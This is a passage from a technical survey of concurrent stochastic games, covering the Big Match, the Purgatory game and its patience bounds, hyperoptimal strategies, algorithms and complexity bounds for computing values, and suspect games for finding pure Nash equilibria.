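If the game never freezes, m never falls below −M, so 0s make up at least half of player 2's choices in the long run. Each 0 earns player 1 a reward of 1, so the limit average is at least 1/2. Overall, player 1's expected payoff is at least M/(2(M + 1)), which is 0.49 for M = 49.

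No strategy guarantees exactly 1/2, for much the same reason as in hide-or-run. Suppose player 2 always picks 1. If player 1 never guesses 1, the average is 0. Otherwise, let p > 0 be the probability that player 1 guesses 1 in the first round where this can happen. Player 2 can switch to 0 in that round and toss coins afterwards, so player 1's expected payoff is (1 − p)/2.

The number m can grow indefinitely, so Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy needs unbounded memory. In *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025) prove that a player who updates the memory at random can play near-optimally in every limit-average game and, with probability close to 1, use only about log n memory states in the first n rounds. This works even if the opponent can see the memory state. Earlier near-optimal strategies, including the one by Mertens and Neyman, use a number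 of states proportional to the number of rounds. In the Big Match, if the updates are deterministic and ignore the round number, the memory must grow in proportion to n.

They also prove that strategies with finitely many memory states are worthless in the Big Match if player 2 can see the current memory state, even when player 1 knows the round number. In earlier work, the same three researchers found near-optimal strategies for absorbing games that use only a clock and finitely many memory states, provided those states are hidden. These strategies still require unbounded memory, because the clock never resets.

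### Purgatory and its tiny probabilities

Even where stationary strategies are enough, they can require probabilities too small to use. Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen measure this in *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience* by a strategy's patience, which is 1 divided by its smallest positive probability. Winning hide-or-run with probability 1 − ε requires a patience of at least 1/ε, and stacking several copies of the game increases this requirement enormously.

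Their game, Purgatory, has n terraces. Dante starts on terrace 1 and wants to climb past terrace n into Paradise. Every day, Lucifer hides a coin showing heads or tails, and Dante guesses which. On terrace i, the outcomes are:

| | Lucifer chooses tails | Lucifer chooses heads |
|---|---|---|
| Dante guesses tails | terrace i + 1 | lost forever |
| Dante guesses heads | back to terrace 1 | terrace i + 1 |

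With a single terrace, the game is hide-or-run. Guessing tails corresponds to running, and choosing heads to throwing. For every n, Dante can reach Paradise with probability arbitrarily close to 1, but he must guess tails very rarely on the lower terraces.

The game with two terraces shows why. Let p₁ and p₂ be Dante's probabilities of guessing tails on terraces 1 and 2, and suppose he wants to limit his risk of losing to ε. Lucifer can choose heads on terrace 2, so p₂ must be at most ε. Lucifer can also choose heads on terrace 1 and tails on terrace 2. Each climb then ends in loss with probability p₁ and in Paradise with probability (1 − p₁)p₂, and otherwise Dante starts again. The ratio of these two probabilities therefore determines his overall risk of losing. For a small ε, this means p₁ can be at most about ε · p₂, which is at most ε².

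With more terraces, Lucifer can choose heads up to terrace i and tails above it. Dante then reaches Paradise only if he guesses tails on every terrace above i, so pᵢ must be small compared with the product of the probabilities above it. From the top down, the limits on pᵢ are roughly ε, ε², ε⁴, ε⁸ and so on. The exponent doubles with each terrace, so the number of digits needed to write the smallest probability grows exponentially with n.

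For seven terraces and a success rate of 3/4, the bounds that Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen prove for stationary strategies give these limits:

| Terrace | Highest permitted probability of guessing tails |
|---|---|
| 7 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 1/12 |
| 5 | 1/144 |
| 4 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻³⁵ |

In the Big Match, player 1 does much better by reacting to the opponent's past choices, but Dante gains little from doing so. Any strategy that guarantees him a success rate of 3/4, even one that uses the history, must at some point give an action a positive probability of at most 3 × 10⁻³⁵.

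This also limits how quickly Dante can win. Suppose a strategy usually succeeded within T days. Over T days, actions with probability at most μ add at most Tμ to his probability of success. If Tμ is small, Dante could drop these actions and keep almost the same guarantee, which contradicts the bound on the probabilities he needs. By this argument, Lucifer can keep Dante in Purgatory for an expected 2 × 10²⁵ years or more.

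When there are many terraces, the problem remains even if Dante settles for a much lower success rate. With 20 terraces, a success rate of 1 in 1,024 still requires a positive probability of at most 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. With seven terraces, however, Dante can toss a fair coin for every guess and reach Paradise within a week with probability 1/128.

These results are consistent with Everett's theorem, but they show that its near-optimal strategies don't always have a short description as ordinary fractions. An algorithm that writes such strategies out in full may therefore need to produce very long output. Lucifer needs no patience, because he cannot guarantee any positive chance of winning and so all his strategies are optimal. *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (2015) presents the Purgatory Duel, a game in which the player who wants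 to avoid the target also needs doubly exponential patience. Asadi and Chatterjee report that doubly exponential patience is enough for near-optimal stationary strategies of both players in every reachability game.

### Strategies that guarantee more than the value

Every strategy of the thrower in hide-or-run is optimal, but Asadi, Brice and Henzinger (2026) showed in *Beyond Optimality* how the thrower can still do better. They call a strategy hyperoptimal if it gives its player strictly more than the value against every strategy of the opponent. The opponent may still be able to push the payoff arbitrarily close to the value.

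Let the thrower's payoff be −1 if the runner gets home and 0 otherwise, so that the value is −1. Number the rounds from 0, and let the thrower throw in round n with probability 2⁻ⁿ⁻². If the runner ever runs with positive probability while the thrower has the snowball, the throw may come in the same round, so the runner risks getting wet. If the runner never runs, the thrower never throws with probability

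(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)(1 − 1/16) … ≈ 0.578,

and the runner then stays behind the hill forever. Every strategy of the runner therefore succeeds with probability strictly below 1. But no single bound below 1 holds for all of them, because running with probability ε in every round still succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε.

A private coin has the same effect. Before the game, the thrower secretly tosses a fair coin. On heads, the thrower never throws, and on tails, the thrower throws with probability 1/2 in every round. The runner can win with probability 1 against either behavior alone, but no single strategy does so against both. A runner who waits for the throw before running gets home safely after tails but waits forever after heads, while a runner who might run earlier risks getting wet after tails.

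De Alfaro and colleagues had already used this coin to show that the thrower can always keep the runner from winning with probability 1. To an observer who cannot see the coin, the thrower seems to throw with probability 1/4 in the first round, then 1/6, 1/10, 1/18 and so on, because each quiet round makes heads more likely. A strategy that uses these changing probabilities instead of the coin needs infinite memory. If the thrower used finite memory that the runner could track, the runner would face a one-player game with finitely many positions. A best reply always exists in such a game, and here it would win with probability 1. When the coin is hidden, the thrower only has to remember one bit, the result of the toss.

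If the runner had an optimal strategy, it would keep the thrower's payoff from exceeding the value, so the thrower could not have a hyperoptimal strategy. Hide-or-run suggests that the converse might hold, meaning that one player has a hyperoptimal strategy whenever the other lacks an optimal one. Asadi, Brice and Henzinger refute this with a variant in which the snowball is explosive and partly hits a runner who is hiding. The table shows the thrower's payoffs, and an endless play again has payoff 0.

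| | Thrower throws | Thrower waits |
|---|---|---|
| Runner runs | 0 | −1 |
| Runner hides | −1/2 | another round |

The value is −1/2. The thrower can guarantee it by throwing with probability 1/2 in every round. If the runner runs, the expected payoff for that round is (1/2) · 0 + (1/2) · (−1) = −1/2. If the runner always hides, the thrower eventually throws and the payoff is −1/2. The runner can keep the thrower's expected payoff to at most −(1 − ε)/2 by running with probability ε in every round.

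As before, the runner has no optimal strategy. If the runner never runs, the thrower can wait forever and get 0. Otherwise, the thrower can wait for the first round in which the runner runs with probability p > 0 and throw then, for a payoff of −(1 − p)/2.

But the thrower has no hyperoptimal strategy either. Take any strategy of the thrower, and let pₙ be the probability of throwing in round n if the game is still going. If every pₙ is above 1/2, the runner can hide in every round. The thrower then eventually throws with probability 1 and gets −1/2. If some pₙ is at most 1/2, the runner can hide before round n and run in round n. The thrower gets −1/2 after throwing before round n, and otherwise has an expected payoff of −(1 − pₙ), which is at most −1/2.

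The coin trick fails here because never throwing is no longer optimal. In plain hide-or-run, the worst result of never throwing is −1, which is also the value of the game. With explosive snowballs, a thrower who never throws still gets −1 if the runner runs at once, but the value is now −1/2.

Asadi and colleagues turn this difference into an exact condition for terminal-reward games with a negative value and only one vertex that the token can leave. They call an action of the opponent critical if, for every optimal stationary strategy, the expected payoff is exactly the value when the game ends in a round where the opponent plays that action. A hyperoptimal strategy exists exactly when some optimal stationary strategy keeps the game going forever against all critical actions. In both snowball games, hiding is the runner's only critical action, and the thrower can keep the game going against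 it only by always waiting. If the value is zero or positive, no hyperoptimal strategy exists.

For games with more vertices and no positive rewards, Asadi and colleagues prove that if a hyperoptimal strategy exists, the player can get one by mixing two optimal stationary strategies. At the start, the player tosses a private coin for each vertex to decide which of the two strategies to follow there. Whether this extends to all terminal-reward games is still open.

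### How common the difficulties are, and whether they matter

A single game can refute a general theorem, but it doesn't show how often similar games arise. Purgatory, for example, was deliberately constructed so that every setback sends Dante to the bottom. Individual reachability games can be checked with quadratic-time algorithms from de Alfaro and colleagues, which find the vertices from which a player can win with probability 1 and those from which the player can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1. From any vertex that is only in the second set, the player has no optimal strategy, as in hide-or-run.

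Bordais studies the tables at individual vertices. For several properties of turn-based games, he identifies the tables that always preserve the property in simple games with only one such table, then proves that games built entirely from these tables also have it. Designers who can restrict themselves to these tables can therefore guarantee the property in advance.

Whether near-optimal play is good enough depends on the application. A device that needs 100 slots to reach a 99 per cent chance of success is delayed by a tenth of a second if each slot lasts a millisecond. That success rate may be too low if the device triggers an emergency brake.

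Because a real controller can have neither infinite memory nor unlimited precision in its probabilities, Chatterjee (2011), in *Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games*, asks from which vertices such a controller can still win a parity game with probability 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. If the precision has a fixed limit, the winning vertices are the same for both goals, and extra memory makes no difference. The controller can choose uniformly at random from a suitable set of actions at each vertex. If the precision is unlimited but the memory is finite, stationary strategies achieve as much as any others.

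In hide-or-run, a runner whose probabilities must be multiples of 1/1000 can succeed with probability 0.999 by running with probability 1/1000 in each round. Memory cannot improve this guarantee, because the thrower can wait until the first round in which the runner might run, then throw.

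## How hard it is to compute a value

For two opposed sides, the existence theorems guarantee a value but mostly don't provide a way to compute it. How hard it is to compute depends on how precise the answer has to be. With a reachability objective, polynomial-time algorithms can decide whether player 1 can force every play to reach the target, whether player 1 can reach it with probability 1, and whether player 1 can reach it with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the value up to an error of ε, or for deciding whether the value is at least a given number α.

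Adding a vertex, "hop", to the battery game separates the first three questions. At this vertex, device 1 can send on frequency A or B while device 2 jams one of them. Device 1 can also switch to the shared channel at (1, 1), where each device has power for one more transmission.

| Device 1 at "hop" | Device 2 jams A | Device 2 jams B |
|---|---|---|
| sends on A | hop | sent |
| sends on B | sent | hop |
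| switches to the shared channel | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

From (1, 0), where device 2 has no power left, device 1 can simply send. At "hop", device 2 can defeat any pure strategy, as in the snowball game with two windows, but device 1 succeeds with probability 1 by tossing a coin in each slot to choose between A and B. From (1, 1), device 1 can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1, but not with probability 1. At (0, 0), device 1's battery is empty and the message is lost.

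### Winning with probability 1

The predecessor iteration used for ATL finds the vertices from which device 1 can force a visit to "sent". It adds (1, 0) and stops. For winning with probability 1, de Alfaro and colleagues start with all vertices and discard the hopeless ones. Each round has three steps:

1. Find the trap, which is the largest set of remaining non-target vertices where device 2 can keep the token. At each vertex of the trap, device 2 needs a single action that works against every action device 1 still has.
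2. Discard the trap, along with any vertex from which device 1 cannot be certain to stay out of it.
3. Delete every action of device 1 that could lead to a discarded vertex.

On the example, the algorithm takes three rounds:

| Round | Trap | Vertices left | Actions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | hop, (1, 1), (1, 0), sent | sending at (1, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | hop, (1, 0), sent | switching at "hop" |
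| 3 | none | hop, (1, 0), sent | none |

In the first round, (1, 1) is not part of the trap, because device 1 may send successfully if device 2 waits there, and may wait and reach (1, 0) if device 2 jams. But sending at (1, 1) could lead to (0, 0), so the algorithm deletes that action. Device 1 can then only wait at (1, 1), and device 2 can hold the token there by waiting too, so (1, 1) is the trap of the second round.

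To win from the remaining vertices, device 1 chooses uniformly at random among the actions it has left. These actions never lead to a discarded vertex. Since there is no trap, device 1 always has at least some fixed positive probability of reaching the target within the next n steps, where n is the number of vertices. Because this holds again after every n steps, device 1 eventually reaches the target with probability 1.

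Every round except the last discards at least one vertex, and a round takes linear time, so the total time is quadratic in the size of the game. If transitions are random, the algorithm's answer depends only on which successors have positive probability, so changing a probability from 9/10 to 1/10 does not affect it.

### Winning with probability close to 1

The algorithm correctly deletes sending at (1, 1) for a player who wants to win with probability 1, because such a player cannot accept any risk of losing. A player who only wants to get close to 1 can take a risk if the chance of escaping the trap is much larger than the chance of losing. Suppose device 1 sends at (1, 1) with probability ε. If device 2 jams, device 1 escapes to (1, 0) with probability 1 − ε and loses with probability ε. If device 2 waits, device 1 escapes with probability ε, with no risk of losing. Device 1 can therefore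 make escape arbitrarily more likely than loss in both cases by choosing a small enough ε.

De Alfaro and colleagues therefore replace the test for traps with one that labels actions to determine whether a player can make this ratio arbitrarily large. An action of player 1 gets label 0 if it carries no risk of loss, and an action of player 2 gets label 0 if player 1 can escape against it with some label-0 action. In the next pass, an action of player 1 gets label 1 if it risks loss only against actions that already have labels, and so on. The ratio can grow without limit exactly when all of player 2's actions eventually get labels. At (1, 1), device 1's waiting and device 2's jamming get label 0, while device 1's sending and device 2's waiting get label 1.

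The labels also determine player 1's strategy, which is to play an action labelled j with probability about εʲ. Suppose both players pick 0, 1 or 2. Player 1 escapes if the numbers are equal, loses if player 1's number is higher, and tries again otherwise. Player 1 should pick 1 with probability ε and 2 with probability ε². Against an opponent who always picks 1, player 1 then escapes with probability ε and loses with probability only ε² in each round. If player 1 picked 1 and 2 equally often, escape and loss would be equally likely against this opponent.

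When the first step uses this test and all of player 1's actions are available again in every round, the algorithm discards only (0, 0) in the example. De Alfaro and colleagues show that careful bookkeeping keeps the running time quadratic.

### Why parity objectives nest these operators

Suppose each success returns the token to (1, 1) with recharged batteries, and device 1 has the Büchi objective of succeeding infinitely often. If device 1 always sends with the same probability ε and device 2 always jams, device 2 wins each attempt with probability ε and so eventually wins one. Device 1 does better by sending with probability ε/2 per slot in the first attempt, ε/4 in the second, ε/8 in the third and so on. The total risk is then at most ε, so the value is still 1, but device 1 has to count its successes and use ever smaller probabilities. Chatterjee credits de Alfaro and Henzinger (2000)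 with an example of a Büchi game in which near-certain winning requires both infinite memory and unlimited precision.

An algorithm for Büchi objectives needs two nested loops. The inner loop finds the vertices from which player 1 can reach T without leaving a set Y. The outer loop shrinks Y to these vertices and runs the inner loop again, because player 1 must be able to return to T after each visit. Parity objectives need another loop for each additional priority.

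In a deterministic turn-based game, the player who moves picks a single successor, so it is enough to check which of the sets in these loops contain that successor. With simultaneous moves, one randomised choice can lead into several of the sets with very different probabilities, so the predecessor operator has to compare several sets at once. For example, *Qualitative Analysis of Concurrent Mean-payoff Games* (2014) considers games in which all rewards are 0 or 1. It uses an operator with three sets to find, in polynomial time, the states from which a player can achieve a limit average of 1 with probability 1.

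Chatterjee reports that the versions of these operators proposed in 2000 for near-certain winning had to be modified before the correctness proof worked. Chatterjee's algorithms for players with finite memory or limited precision take O(n^(2d+3)) time, where n is the size of the game and 2d is the number of priorities, which is polynomial only if the number of priorities is fixed.

### Approximating the value from below

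Value iteration assigns 1 to the target and 0 to every other vertex, then repeatedly applies Shapley's operator without discounting. *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen, 2010) explains that the number at a vertex after t updates is the value of the game in which player 1 must reach the target within t steps. More time never hurts player 1, so the numbers never decrease, and they converge to the true value. At (1, 1) they are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ..., with 1 − 1/t after t updates.

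Strategy iteration improves a stationary strategy of player 1, starting with one that chooses uniformly among the moves. Each round fixes this strategy, which leaves player 2 with a one-player problem that linear programming can solve. The solution gives the probability of reaching the target that this strategy guarantees from each vertex. The algorithm then uses these probabilities to form the matrix game at each vertex, and adopts player 1's optimal mixture wherever the game's value exceeds the current guarantee. At (1, 1), device 1 sends with probability 1/2 at first, then 1/3, then 1/4, and the guarantees are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4.

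The algorithm must leave the strategy unchanged where nothing improves. At (1, 0), device 1 is already certain to succeed. Waiting leads back to a vertex worth 1, so in the matrix game it looks as good as sending. If the algorithm switched to waiting, device 1 would never send. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2012), in *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games*, exclude such strategies by requiring that, whatever player 2 does, the play reaches with probability 1 either the target or a vertex with no path to the target. They prove that their update rule preserves this property.

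### When to stop

Both methods approach the value only from below, and a small change between updates does not mean that the error is small. At (1, 1), update 1,001 changes the estimate by less than 0.000001, although the error is still about 0.001.

Iterating from above does not solve this problem. Suppose player 1 can either wait at a vertex or take a gamble that reaches the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise loses. The value is 1/2, but the update replaces the current estimate x by max(x, 1/2), so an iteration that starts at 1 stays at 1.

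A valid upper bound has to come from a strategy of player 2, who wants to avoid the target. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2008), in *Termination Criteria for Solving Concurrent Safety and Reachability Games*, showed how to improve player 2's strategies and proposed stopping when the two players' guarantees are close enough. Improving these strategies one vertex at a time can get stuck before reaching the value, so the algorithm also solves an auxiliary turn-based game, whose size is exponential in the number of actions. The 2012 article reports a serious error in an earlier convergence theorem for safety games, illustrates it with an example and proves convergence for a modified algorithm. Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger gave a stopping criterion for value iteration in 2025, according to Asadi and Chatterjee.

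A stopping rule does not make the iteration any faster. Hansen and colleagues prove that, with N vertices outside the target and m actions per player, both value iteration and strategy iteration can need 2^(m^Θ(N)) updates, where Θ(N) means a quantity proportional to N. They ran strategy iteration on Purgatory with seven terraces, where Dante's true value is 1:

| Iterations | Probability guaranteed from terrace 1 |
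|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.069 |
| 10,000 | 0.134 |
| 1 million | 0.194 |
| 100 million | 0.248 |

After 100 million iterations, the computer's floating-point numbers were no longer precise enough to represent the strategy.

The matching upper bound follows from a limit on how small the probabilities in a near-optimal strategy need to be. Suppose every positive probability in such a strategy is at least 1/ℓ. From any vertex where player 2 cannot rule out the target, player 1 reaches the target within N steps with probability at least 1/ℓᴺ. After kNℓᴺ steps, the probability that the play is still undecided is at most e⁻ᵏ, so kNℓᴺ updates are enough for a good approximation. Since ℓ never needs to be more than doubly exponential, the number of updates needed is also at most doubly exponential.

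### Irrational values and exact comparison

Irrational values occur not only with discounting but also in reachability games whose transition probabilities are all rational. Suppose that whenever both devices wait at (1, 1) in the battery game, the link breaks for good with probability 1/2. The matrix game at (1, 1) then has an entry x/2 where it previously had x, and the value satisfies

x = 1/(2 − x/2), or x² − 4x + 2 = 0.

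The solution between 0 and 1 is 2 − √2, about 0.586. The random breakdown is not essential, because the two players can produce a fair coin flip through their own choices.

An algorithm therefore cannot always write the value as a fraction and compare it with α. Approximating the value does not settle the comparison either, because a value very close to α may be above it, below it or equal to it. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that exact comparison is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which asks whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers is at most a given number. Nobody knows whether this problem is in NP.

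The usual approach turns the question into a statement about real numbers. Player 1's probabilities and the value at each vertex become unknowns, and the rules of the game become polynomial equations and inequalities between them. Algorithms for the first-order theory of the reals can decide the resulting statements in polynomial memory, but the running time may be exponential. Hansen and colleagues call this approach "astronomically more practical" than strategy iteration on games like Purgatory, though still not practical.

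### The bounds of 2026

In November 2026, Asadi and Chatterjee improved the known bounds for both approximation and exact comparison. Their results use the following classes:

| Class | Problems in it |
|---|---|
| NP | yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time |
| coNP | the same, with short proofs for "no" |
| TFNP | search problems that always have a short solution, which a program can check in polynomial time |
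| ∃ℝ | questions that reduce to whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution |
| co-∃ℝ | questions that reduce to whether such a system has no real solution |

The gap problem, the yes-or-no version of approximation, is to decide whether the value is at least α + ε or at most α − ε. Either answer is accepted for values in between. An NP oracle is an imaginary subroutine that solves any problem in NP in a single step.

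| Problem | Before | Asadi and Chatterjee |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | TFNP with an NP oracle | TFNP |
| Gap problem | NP and coNP, each with an NP oracle | NP and coNP |
| Exact comparison, reachability | in co-∃ℝ; at least as hard as square-root sum | in ∃ℝ and co-∃ℝ; PosSLP-hard |
| Exact comparison, limit average | in PSPACE; at least as hard as square-root sum | in ∃ℝ and co-∃ℝ; PosSLP-hard |

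The first two rows hold for reachability and limit averages, and Asadi and Chatterjee extend them to parity objectives. The input gives the allowed error ε in binary, so an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ adds only about 100 bits to the input.

Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński claimed the result for the gap problem in 2004, for reachability with a fixed error. Their method was to guess a near-optimal strategy and check it, but Etessami and Yannakakis found the proof incorrect. Later work on Purgatory and similar games showed that the guessed strategy could require exponentially many digits. Frederiksen and Miltersen shortened its description in 2013 by using floating-point numbers, but checking the strategy still needed an NP oracle to search through the opponent's replies.

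Asadi and Chatterjee keep the strategy but avoid writing out its digits. They write each number as a short sum of signed powers of two, with the exponents in binary. For example, 1 − 2^(−1,000,000) takes two terms instead of a million binary digits. Floating-point notation can express 1 and 2^(−1,000,000) briefly, but not their difference. A program can add, subtract, multiply and compare these sums exactly in polynomial time.

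The proof first replaces the limit average with a discounted payoff whose discount factor is 1 − 2^(−2^B), where B is polynomial in the size of the input. For reachability, it gives the target a reward of 1 and keeps the token there. A solution then consists of a stationary strategy for each player, with lower and upper bounds at every vertex on what each strategy achieves against a best reply. To check a lower bound L for player 1's strategy, a program verifies, at every vertex and for every action of player 2, that L is at most the immediate reward times one minus the discount factor, plus the expected L at the next vertex times the discount factor. If this holds everywhere, the strategy guarantees L, so the program doesn't need to search through player 2's strategies.

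Discounting prevents false bounds from passing the check. In the game with the gamble, waiting forever guarantees only 0. Without discounting, the bound L = 1 would still pass, because the check would require only 1 ≤ 1. With discount factor λ, the check requires 1 ≤ λ, which is false.

The hardest part of the proof is showing that short bounds exist. Suppose one vertex gives a reward of 1/3 forever, and another gives a reward of 0 once and then leads to the first. Their values are 1/3 and λ/3, which agree in exponentially many binary digits. Rounding both values to the same short number would violate the check, because the second bound must be at most λ times the first.

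Asadi and Chatterjee therefore round the gaps between neighbouring values instead. They first multiply each gap by a factor just below 1, using slightly larger factors for gaps between higher values. The resulting lower bound is a convex function of the true value. A convex function applied to an average never gives more than the average of its outputs, so the inequalities hold despite the rounding.

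The complexity bounds for exact comparison rely on a gap: a value other than α differs from α by at least some doubly exponentially small amount. Comparing the discounted value with a threshold slightly below α therefore gives the right answer. If the value is at least α, real numbers describing a strategy for player 1 and its lower bounds prove this, so the problem is in ∃ℝ. If the value is below α, a strategy and upper bounds for player 2 prove this, so the problem is also in co-∃ℝ.

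PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether a short arithmetic program produces a positive integer. The program starts from 0 and 1 and may add, subtract and multiply. It can compute 2 in one step and then square it 30 times, which gives an integer with more than a billion binary digits. Asadi and Chatterjee translate such programs into games. They represent a number between −1 and 1 as the probability of reaching the target minus the probability of missing it. If two vertices represent x and y, a third vertex where both players randomise can represent xy/8. Since the program's integers may be far larger than 1, they encode each integer as a ratio between the numbers at two vertices.

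In these games, each player has two actions, all transitions are deterministic, and every play ends after a bounded number of steps. With exact arithmetic, value iteration would find the value after at most n updates, where n is the number of vertices. The only difficulty is that the numbers can need exponentially many digits.

In October 2026, Meiburg and OpenAI each released a preprint claiming that ∃ℝ lies in the counting hierarchy, a family of classes within PSPACE based on counting the solutions of NP problems. Asadi and Chatterjee describe both claims as not yet verified, and note that if ∃ℝ is in the counting hierarchy, exact comparison is too. Allender and colleagues showed in 2009 that PosSLP is in the counting hierarchy.

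### From short proofs to fast algorithms

The doubly exponential bounds apply only to value iteration and strategy iteration, and other methods can be much faster on the same games. On Purgatory, the algorithm for near-certain winning takes quadratic time to establish that every terrace has value 1. It cannot compute values strictly between 0 and 1, but iteration can be fast for those. In the battery game with the fragile link, once value iteration has assigned 1 to (1, 0), it gives 0.5, 0.571, 0.583 and 0.585 at (1, 1), and each further update reduces the error by a factor of nearly six.

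Membership in TFNP guarantees a short solution that is easy to check, but not a fast way to find one, and trying every candidate can take exponential time. Approximation is still unlikely to be NP-hard, because the gap problem can be NP-complete only if NP = coNP.

A polynomial-time algorithm for approximating these values would also work for turn-based games with random transitions, where the same question has been open for decades. A proof that no such algorithm exists would show that P ≠ NP, because the approximation problem is in TFNP, and every problem in TFNP would have a polynomial-time algorithm if P were equal to NP.

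## Finding equilibria in deterministic strategies

In a pure Nash equilibrium of a deterministic game, the players follow one agreed play and punish anyone who leaves it. Bouyer and colleagues assume that players see only the vertices, so the others may not know whom to punish. Suppose only device 1 should send on the shared channel, where a message gets through only if exactly one device sends. If a collision follows, device 2 or device 3 must also have sent. Device 1 cannot tell which, so its response has to deter both.

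Bouyer and colleagues reduce the search for such an equilibrium to a turn-based game between two players, Eve and Adam. Eve tries to show that a given play is the outcome of an equilibrium, and Adam looks for a profitable deviation.

### The suspect game

Let π be the play in question. A position of the suspect game consists of a vertex v and a set P of suspects, which at first contains all players. In each round, Eve proposes an action tuple a for v. Adam sees the proposal and picks the next vertex w. The suspects for this step are the players who could have moved the token to w by changing only their own action:

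Susp(v, w, a) = { i : δ(v, a[i → b]) = w for some action b in Aᵢ(v) },

where a[i → b] is the tuple a with player i's action replaced by b. The new set of suspects is P ∩ Susp(v, w, a).

If Adam picks the vertex to which a leads, he obeys Eve. Every player in P then remains a suspect, because each could have caused this step by playing as proposed. If he picks another vertex, only players who could have caused the deviation by themselves remain in P.

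The set P never grows, so it eventually stops changing. Eve wins if the resulting play is no better than π for every player who remains a suspect forever. If P becomes empty, Eve wins whatever happens next, because no player could have produced the play by deviating alone.

For the shared channel, the suspects after one step depend on Eve's proposal and Adam's choice of vertex as follows. A dash means that no single device could have caused the step.

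| Eve's proposal | s1 | s2 | s3 | idle | collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only device 1 sends | all | – | – | {1} | {2, 3} |
| nobody sends | {1} | {2} | {3} | all | – |
| devices 1 and 2 send | {2} | {1} | – | – | all |
| all three send | – | – | – | – | all |

In the last row, a device that stops sending goes unnoticed, because the other two still collide.

Bouyer and colleagues prove that π is the outcome of a pure Nash equilibrium if and only if Eve has a winning strategy that produces π when Adam always obeys.

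Suppose first that π is the outcome of an equilibrium σ. After every history, Eve proposes the action tuple that σ prescribes. Take any play ρ that Adam can produce against this strategy, and any player i who remains a suspect throughout. At every step of ρ, if the others follow σ, player i has an action that leads to the vertex Adam chose. These actions form a strategy with which i produces ρ while the others follow σ. Since σ is an equilibrium, ρ is no better for i than π, so Eve wins.

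Conversely, suppose that Eve has such a winning strategy. The players can work out Adam's moves, and therefore Eve's next proposal, from the vertices visited so far. Each player's strategy is to play their part of that proposal. If nobody deviates, the result is π. If player i alone deviates, i remains a suspect at every step, because i's actual actions explain Adam's choice of vertex. Eve's strategy is winning, so the resulting play is no better for i than π.

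The proof works for infinite games and for any preferences over plays, but it needs pure strategies and deterministic transitions. If chance could also lead to an unexpected vertex, reaching one would not show that a player had deviated. A player still cannot gain from a randomised deviation, because it only mixes plays that are no better for that player than π.

### Two equilibria on the shared channel

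Suppose that each device's goal is to succeed infinitely often, and let π be the play that stays at s1 forever. Device 1 reaches its goal, so Eve only has to stop devices 2 and 3. She always proposes that device 1 send alone. If Adam picks "collision", devices 2 and 3 become the suspects. From then on, he can pick only s1 or "collision", because any other vertex would clear both. Neither suspect ever gets a message through, so Eve wins. The strategy works without identifying which device interfered, because device 1 blocks both suspects by sending. The same strategies are also an equilibrium if each device needs only one success.

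The play that stays at "idle" forever is also an equilibrium outcome if the devices want infinitely many successes. If Adam moves to s1, only device 1 is a suspect. Eve then proposes in every round that devices 2 and 3 send. Adam can keep device 1 under suspicion only by picking "collision" each time, so device 1 never succeeds again and misses its goal. But if one success is enough, device 1 has already won when the token reaches s1, and no later punishment can change that. So "nobody ever sends" is not an equilibrium for this objective.

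Players can't always punish several suspects at once. Suppose that after a collision, device 1 had to hand the channel over for good to device 2 or device 3. Whichever suspect it chose would do better than on the play that stays at s1, so that play would no longer be an equilibrium outcome. Yet device 1 could deter either rival if it knew which one had sent.

### Keeping the search finite

Bouyer and colleagues prove that the number of reachable positions in the suspect game is polynomial in the size of the full transition table, even though k players have 2ᵏ possible sets of suspects. When Adam first disobeys at a vertex v, every remaining suspect must have at least two actions there. If p suspects remain, the table therefore has at least 2ᵖ entries for v. Every later set of suspects is a subset of these p players, so there are at most 2ᵖ such sets. With 20 devices, for example, a collision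 can leave 19 suspects, who have about half a million subsets, while the table has about a million entries for each vertex.

This argument fails if the input describes the transitions with an ordered list of conditions. Deciding whether an equilibrium with given payoffs exists is then PSPACE-hard for reachability, safety and Büchi objectives.

The search also needs a finite description of π. If payoffs depend only on which vertices occur and which occur infinitely often, every pure equilibrium can be converted into one with the same payoffs whose play is a finite path followed by a cycle repeated forever. In a game with n vertices, the path and the cycle each have at most n² steps. The construction adds one missing vertex at a time, using steps from the original play but skipping its detours. If a player deviates, the others respond as they would have at the corresponding point of the original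 play.

### Equilibria within payoff bounds

If each device's objective is to have infinitely many successes, the channel has equilibria with zero, one, two or three winners. A designer will usually want to know whether there is an equilibrium with suitable payoffs, such as one in which devices 1 and 2 win. The input to the constrained existence problem therefore includes a lower and an upper bound on each player's payoff.

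With win-or-lose objectives, a player who already wins on π cannot improve. Eve only has to ensure that the losers on π still lose if they remain suspects. Bouyer and colleagues obtain the following results, which they compare with the complexity of deciding whether one player can force a win:

| Objective | Can a player force a win? | Is there an equilibrium within the bounds? |
|---|---|---|
| Büchi | PTIME-complete | PTIME-complete |
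| Reachability, safety, co-Büchi | PTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| Parity | in NP and coNP | complete for polynomial time with one batch of NP queries |
| Rabin | NP-complete | the same as for parity |
| Streett | coNP-complete | at least as hard as for parity; in PSPACE |
| Muller | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Rabin and Streett objectives are defined by pairs (Q, R) of vertex sets. A Rabin objective requires that, for at least one pair, the play visits Q infinitely often and R only finitely often. A Streett objective requires that, for every pair, the play visits R infinitely often if it visits Q infinitely often. The strong fairness constraint on the railway crossing is a Streett objective, with Q for the chances to grant permission and R for the grants.

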